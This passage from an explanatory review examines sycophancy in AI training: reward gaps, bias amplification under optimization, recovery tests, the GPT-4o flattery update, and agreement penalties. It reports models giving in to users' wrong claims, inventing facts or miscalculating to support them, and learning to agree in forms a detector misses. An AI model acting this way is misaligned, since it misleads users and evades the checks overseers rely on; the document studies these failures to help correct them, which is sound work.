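A correction can also reduce the number of biased answers while making the remaining ones harder to spot. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six older models questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion. On questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion, Qwen 2.5 7B switched to the user's answer 38% of the time when answering directly and 8% when reasoning step by step first. Reasoning reduced switching in most of the models, but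 Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often with reasoning (17%) than without it (8%).

When models reasoned but still gave in to the user, they often argued for one answer and then abruptly concluded with the user's. Sometimes they made calculation errors or invented facts that supported the user. On questions with no right answer, they tended to list only the advantages of the user's choice. In the three models whose text Feng and colleagues analysed, this reasoning resembled ordinary reasoning in length, vocabulary and tone. An official might find a wrong recommendation more convincing if a page of argument supports it. Testing raters on reasoning with planted errors would show whether they catch such faults.

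Bias can also move from one feature to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that deducted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it.

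Sycophancy did not change significantly in that experiment, but it can also be linked to length. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour sycophancy in some settings.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or overcorrected. They construct cases that differ only in the model that training starts from. All such scores are identical across these cases, even scores that use the true quality of each answer, but the trained models turn out differently. Training changes which answers a model gives, and the new answers may not resemble the fixed set.

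To tell the cases apart, researchers have to train models with and without the correction, or have the reward model choose among many fresh answers, and then measure quality and other biases in the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough to show that its correction had succeeded in this sense.

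### The recovery test

An older example of hidden bias comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Researchers had tried to remove gender stereotypes from embeddings by deleting the direction associated with gender. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that a classifier could still identify which words had been stereotypically male or female, because words with the same stereotype remained close together.

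A similar test for ratings is to try to predict an official's prior from the corrected scores. All the officials rate the same equally good memos, some of which recommend public provision and others contracting out. Researchers train a classifier on some officials' corrected scores and known priors, then use it to predict the other officials' priors from their corrected scores. If equal numbers of officials hold each view and no bias remains, the classifier should be right about half the time.

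This can reveal biases that cancel out across topics, such as favouring memos that match an official's prior on elder care but marking such memos down on road maintenance. If each bias shifts the difference between two memos' scores by 1 point, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, a classifier that compares the two topics will identify the official's prior 76% of the time.

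The memos should call for judgments where the justified agreement effect is zero, such as what a cost table shows. Otherwise, one could infer the prior even from a perfectly fair official's scores. The measure of the prior must also be separate from any measure used in the correction, for the same reason as in an equivalence test.

A classifier can predict the priors even when the remaining bias is small. If the bias in each pair of memos is a quarter of the noise, the classifier is right 60% of the time with one pair per official and 79% of the time with ten. Researchers therefore need to estimate the size of the bias and compare it with the tolerance margin. A classifier that does no better than chance may be too weak or have too little data, so researchers should also check that it can recover the priors from *uncorrected* scores.

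Fein and colleagues ran a related test on activations. They trained classifiers to distinguish long answers from short ones, removed one direction from the activations, and then trained new classifiers on what was left. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random long answer above a random short one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, even though removing a direction had shrunk that model's length gap to 3 points. Information left in the activations may not affect the scores now, but the model could learn to use it with further training.

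The same test helps explain the poor results for user agreement. Before removal, the classifiers already had trouble distinguishing agreement with a user who was right from agreement with one who was wrong (AUCs from 0.49 to 0.77). Fein and colleagues conclude that both kinds of agreement share a direction, so removing it affects both.

DIR needs a recovery test with a new classifier because it already trains the reward model to make one classifier fail, and a different classifier might still recover information that the first one missed.

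### Comparing different families

These head-to-head studies mostly compare methods that work in similar ways. Direction removal and the calibration method from Huang and colleagues both edit a reward model's scores, while DIR and InfoRM change how it learns. PRISM and the methods it was compared with correct AI judges, and PPI and DSL correct statistical estimates. Debate has been compared directly only with consultancy, which is not a proposed correction for bias.

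None of these studies compares hiding the conclusion with balancing raters who hold opposed views, or compares either method with adjusting for measured priors. They also don't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should improve the ratings or edit the reward model instead. Mahoney's study included reviewers who saw no results, which allows a small comparison between hiding a conclusion and showing it, and Carro and colleagues' majority votes show what happens when raters share a prior, but neither result ranks one type of correction method against another.

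Correction methods can be compared fairly because every family of methods can rank the same memos. Debate judges could pick the better of two memos, a balanced panel could average its ratings, and an edited reward model could score both. Researchers could give each method the same pairs and the same budget, then compare how often it ranks the sound memo first when that memo agrees with the original raters' views and when it conflicts with them.

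Researchers should also test corrections in combination, since hiding the conclusion and balancing the panel might remove much of the same bias. They could compare four groups (neither correction, each one alone, and both) to see whether the second correction removes enough additional bias to be worth using.

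## How much remaining bias can a training signal tolerate?

Before training a system on corrected ratings, developers have to decide how much bias they can accept, since even the best correction will probably leave some. A bias can matter a great deal in training even if it hardly matters in a table of average ratings.

### From a reward gap to a rise in agreement

Suppose an official mistakenly tells the system that contracting out elder care will cost more over five years. The system can agree with the official or correct the mistake. The *reward gap*, Δ, is the reward model's average score for answers that agree minus its average score for answers that correct.

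Shapira and colleagues start from the usual training objective, which is reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model (the model before this stage of training). The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β is the optimization pressure, which is larger when the penalty is weaker.

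In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another. Then

odds of agreement after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

If the base model agrees half the time, βΔ = 1 raises agreement to 73% and βΔ = 3 raises it to 95%. Only the product of β and Δ matters, so whether a reward gap Δ is small depends on how hard the developers will train. At β = 10, keeping the rise under 2 percentage points requires a gap of at most 0.008.

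A reward gap of 0.008 is a tiny bias in the ratings. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so at 0.008 they choose the agreeing answer in 50.2% of such pairs. If they choose it in 55%, the gap is 0.2, and training at β = 10 raises agreement from 50% to 88%.

Showing that raters' preference is within 0.2 percentage points of even would take more than half a million independent comparisons, according to the sample-size calculation for equivalence tests. Showing that agreement rose by less than 2 percentage points after training would take about 10,700 answers each from the base model and the trained one. The bias is much easier to measure after training because training magnifies it.

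### The base model's uncertainty

Real answers get many different scores. For this general case, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / average of e^(β*r*)

where *A* is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and both the covariance and the average are over the base model's answers. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight, e^(β*r*), than correcting ones. Writing *p* for the base model's agreement rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change is

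*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / [*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*)*m*₀]

If scores vary in the same way in both groups, except that agreeing answers get Δ more, this reduces to the simple odds formula.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the base model agrees half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Agreement before training | After βΔ = 1 | After βΔ = 3 | After βΔ = 5 | Largest gap that keeps the rise under 2 points at β = 10 |
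|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% | 0.008 |
| 5% | 13% | 51% | 89% | 0.036 |
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 60% | 0.112 |

Shapira and colleagues write that a base model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification. That is about right for βΔ = 1, but when βΔ is large enough, even a model that almost never agreed with the mistake will usually agree with it after training. A system that knows arithmetic well can therefore tolerate more bias in ratings of arithmetic than in ratings of five-year cost forecasts, where it may have little idea who is right.

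### Correct answers earn reward too

The reward gap is the bias towards agreement minus the reward for correctness. In the rating model, the bias is *b*, and the reward for correctness is *a* times the difference in quality. A bias of 0.3 can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on the reward for correctness. This table again assumes 50% agreement before training and β = 10.

| Reward for being correct | Reward gap with a bias of 0.3 | Agreement after training | Largest bias that keeps the rise under 2 points |
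|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 12% | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | +0.2 | 88% | 0.108 |
| 0 | +0.3 | 95% | 0.008 |

Policy advice usually belongs in the lower two rows. Raters can't yet check a five-year forecast, so a correct one gets little more reward than a wrong one, and questions of value may have no correct answer to reward.

A correction can also reduce the bias and still make the trained system worse. Suppose a new rating form cuts the bias from 0.3 to 0.2 but confuses raters, so that the reward for correctness falls from 0.25 to 0.1. The gap between the bias and the reward for correctness grows from 0.05 to 0.1, and agreement after training rises from 62% to 73%.

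These formulas describe the end point of ideal training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the path to it. In the training methods it analyses, an answer mainly becomes more likely if it scores above the model's current average, and it gains faster if the model already gives it often. A common answer with a middling score can therefore crowd out a rare answer with a better one. In one demonstration, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre answer earned 0.8 and all others earned −1. The model first settled on the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the researchers deliberately mis-scored the mediocre answer as −1, the model went straight to the best one.

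A negative reward gap is therefore a weaker guarantee than it looks. If a bonus for agreement raises the reward for a common wrong answer to just below that of the right one, training may get stuck on the wrong answer for a long time. But a bonus that leaves the agreeing answer's reward below the model's current average is usually harmless. Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how much the trained model improved. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that were probably harmless. High measured accuracy therefore doesn't justify relaxing the tolerance margin.

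### Why average gaps mislead

A few answers with very high scores can reverse the effect that the average gap predicts. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0, but 1% are so charming that they score 3. The average gap is −0.97, strongly in favour of correction. Starting from 50% agreement, the results are:

| Optimization pressure | Agreement after training |
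|---|---|
| β = 1 | 30% |
| β = 2 | 40% |
| β = 3 | 80% |

Light training makes the system more honest, but stronger training makes charming answers the norm. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite example, in which rare, excellent corrections eventually become the norm. A light training run may therefore have the opposite effect to a full one.

Bias can also be concentrated in a few topics or users. If the gap is 0.3 on a tenth of requests and zero on the rest, the average gap is 0.03. At β = 10, overall agreement rises by only 4.5 points, but agreement on the affected requests rises from 50% to 95%.

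The bias in real preference data can vary with how much is at stake for the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's lean towards the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena was 7.8 percentage points when the stakes were low and 16.3 when they were high. In hh-rlhf, it fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. A developer who used one average for both datasets would set the margin too loosely for high-stakes questions in Chatbot Arena and low-stakes questions in hh-rlhf.

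### The same gap in four uses

Developers also use reward scores without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-N*, the system writes *N* answers and delivers the one with the highest score. An answer wins if the other *N* − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability *U*^(*N*−1), where *U* is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than this one. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is exactly

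*N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N*−1))

This formula depends only on how the answers rank, so the size of the gap matters only relative to the spread of the scores. If a model agreed half the time and all its agreeing answers scored 0.001 higher than all its correcting ones, with no other variation in the scores, best-of-4 would pick an agreeing answer 94% of the time.

For a more realistic comparison, suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 0.1, and half of the original answers agree with the user.

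| Use of the scores | Share of agreeing answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reporting average scores | 50% |
| Filtering data, keeping the top half | 52% |
| Filtering data, keeping the top tenth | 54% |
| Best-of-16 | 54% |
| Best-of-64 | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 10 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 30 | 95% |

If the municipality only publishes average scores, agreeing memos look 0.1 better than they should, and the error doesn't grow. Keeping the top half of a dataset just reaches a 2-point limit. But developers often filter, retrain and filter again. If each round had the same effect on the odds, ten rounds would raise agreement to 69%. A correction that is good enough for reporting or one round of filtering may be far too weak for reinforcement learning.

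### How common are positive gaps?

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting ones by instructing it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

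Part of the remaining bias may be a preference for tone. A model instructed to be supportive may write more warmly or with fewer hedges, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Forcing an even split also leaves out the base model's uncertainty. A positive gap does little harm under moderate pressure on a question the model would nearly always answer correctly.

They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They sorted prompts by sign and had a different model answer them with best-of-*N*. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. Because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, the test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. This is useful because developers usually have to test a reward model before the system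 they want to train exists. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it, but that is a single comparison.

### What happened in training runs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a small bias grow during training. They had an AI judge reward a small Llama model according to written criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, one run used criteria that emphasised it and another used criteria that favoured its opposite. The researchers didn't ask for sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views."

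| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement when the criteria emphasised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

A developer with a 2-point margin would have passed this judge at step 500 and failed it at step 1,000, so the test run has to be as long as the real one. The researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions, so the table shows how a bias can grow but not how large it usually is.

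The bias can also be invisible in the training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, a language model with public training data, gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Yet only 4% of the data were conversations with more than one turn, and they found no example in which a model wrongly gave in.

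The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the result. Ordinary training on the preferred answers alone caused less than half the increase that DPO did.

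Blank and colleagues then removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, choosing those that a detection method linked most strongly to sycophancy, but this barely helped. So a developer who inspects preference data pair by pair and finds nothing wrong has not shown that the bias is within the margin. However, preference training doesn't always add sycophancy. In Tülu 3, another open model, the sycophancy rate fell slightly at the same stage.

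### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

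A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal has a reward gap of −0.1 and user ratings have one of +0.2. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined gap is −0.04. Two teams each propose a change that moves 10 percentage points of weight from the main signal to user ratings. Either change alone gives a gap of −0.01, which still favours correction. Both together give +0.02, which at β = 10 raises agreement from 50% to 55%. So how much bias developers can tolerate in one signal depends on all the others, and they have to test the combination they will use.

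Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users generally looked good. But none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and the trials relied on signs that users liked the model, which too much agreement can produce. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later promised to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a release. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and did not publish training runs that isolate each change.

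### Subtracting a penalty

If the remaining gap is too large, developers can deduct reward from answers that agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction that prevents agreement from rising above the base model's level:

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)}

When scores are constant within each group, the deduction equals the reward gap, if the gap is positive. With a gap of 0.2, developers would subtract 0.2 from the scores of agreeing answers, and agreement would stay at 50%. In the example with the charming answers, the deduction is zero at β = 1 and β = 2 but 0.47 at β = 3, so developers who train harder must recalculate it. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, the one produced by this deduction is closest to the result of ordinary training.

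Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test either version in training.

Both versions need a detector for agreement, and small gaps in detection can make them fail. Suppose half of the base model's answers agree with the user, but the detector misses a fifth of these because they agree through selective framing instead of saying "you're right." The reward gap is 0.2, β is 10, and developers subtract 0.2 from the reward of every agreeing answer that the detector catches. After training, the detector finds agreement in 24% of answers, down from 40%, but the true rate has risen from 50% to 69% because the model has learned to agree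 in the way that the detector misses. Developers therefore need to check the result with a second detector that they don't use in training.

The penalty also requires developers to know that the user is wrong, and for a five-year cost forecast, nobody may know yet. Correct answers to such questions earn the least reward, so the system can tolerate the least bias on the same questions where the penalty is hardest to apply.

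According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a related method in GPT-5, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The models differed in many other ways, so the reward signal may not explain all of this large improvement. OpenAI also did not state whether training and evaluation used different scorers.

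### Choosing the margin

One possible standard is that training must not make a system more sycophantic than its base model. Shapira and colleagues' penalty is based on this condition, which developers can apply without choosing a numerical limit. But the result depends heavily on which model counts as the base.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of five open models at different stages of training. Every model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt before it had any training on instructions or preferences. A rule that forbids training from amplifying bias would let developers keep that initial lean. The tendency to give in when a user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" came mostly from later training. In Tülu 3 it was worst after training on example answers, and preference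 training then reduced it, though not to the original level. Tülu 3's preference training would therefore pass such a rule if compared with the model just before it, but fail if compared with the original model.

Yao and colleagues also show that a model can give in less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight. A model switches to the suggested answer only when the suggestion's effect is larger than the lead its own answer had. Later training made that lead 2 to 20 times larger, so models switched less even when the suggestion moved them just as much. The larger lead would also keep a model from accepting a correction when the user is right.

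A second option is a fixed margin, such as a rise of no more than 2 percentage points in agreement with false beliefs. This is easy to test, and the formulas convert it into a limit on the reward gap. But a 2-point rise means something different for a system that started at 1% than for one that started at 50%. A limit on the final rate avoids this problem and doesn't depend on the base model.

The third position is to accept some bias, because simple corrections to reward models can reduce helpful agreement more than harmful agreement. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 requests, and a correction lowers agreement with wrong users from 40% to 20% and agreement with right users from 95% to 88%. The correction prevents 4 false agreements but causes 5.6 false disagreements, so it's worth using only if a false agreement is at least 1.4 times as harmful as a false disagreement. That seems likely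 when an official is about to sign a ten-year contract, but unlikely when the official is checking the spelling of a street name.

The most defensible choice is probably a fixed limit on false agreement in the group of requests where it is most common, and a minimum rate of helpful agreement. Developers should set both according to the harm each error would do, and test the fully trained system against them. Requiring no more false agreement than the base model shows is better as an additional warning, since a rise during training is a sign that the reward favours agreement even if the final rate is acceptable.

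Developers should also test the system with the user information it will have in the finished product. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A system could stay within a 2-point limit in the laboratory and exceed it once developers turn on its memory.
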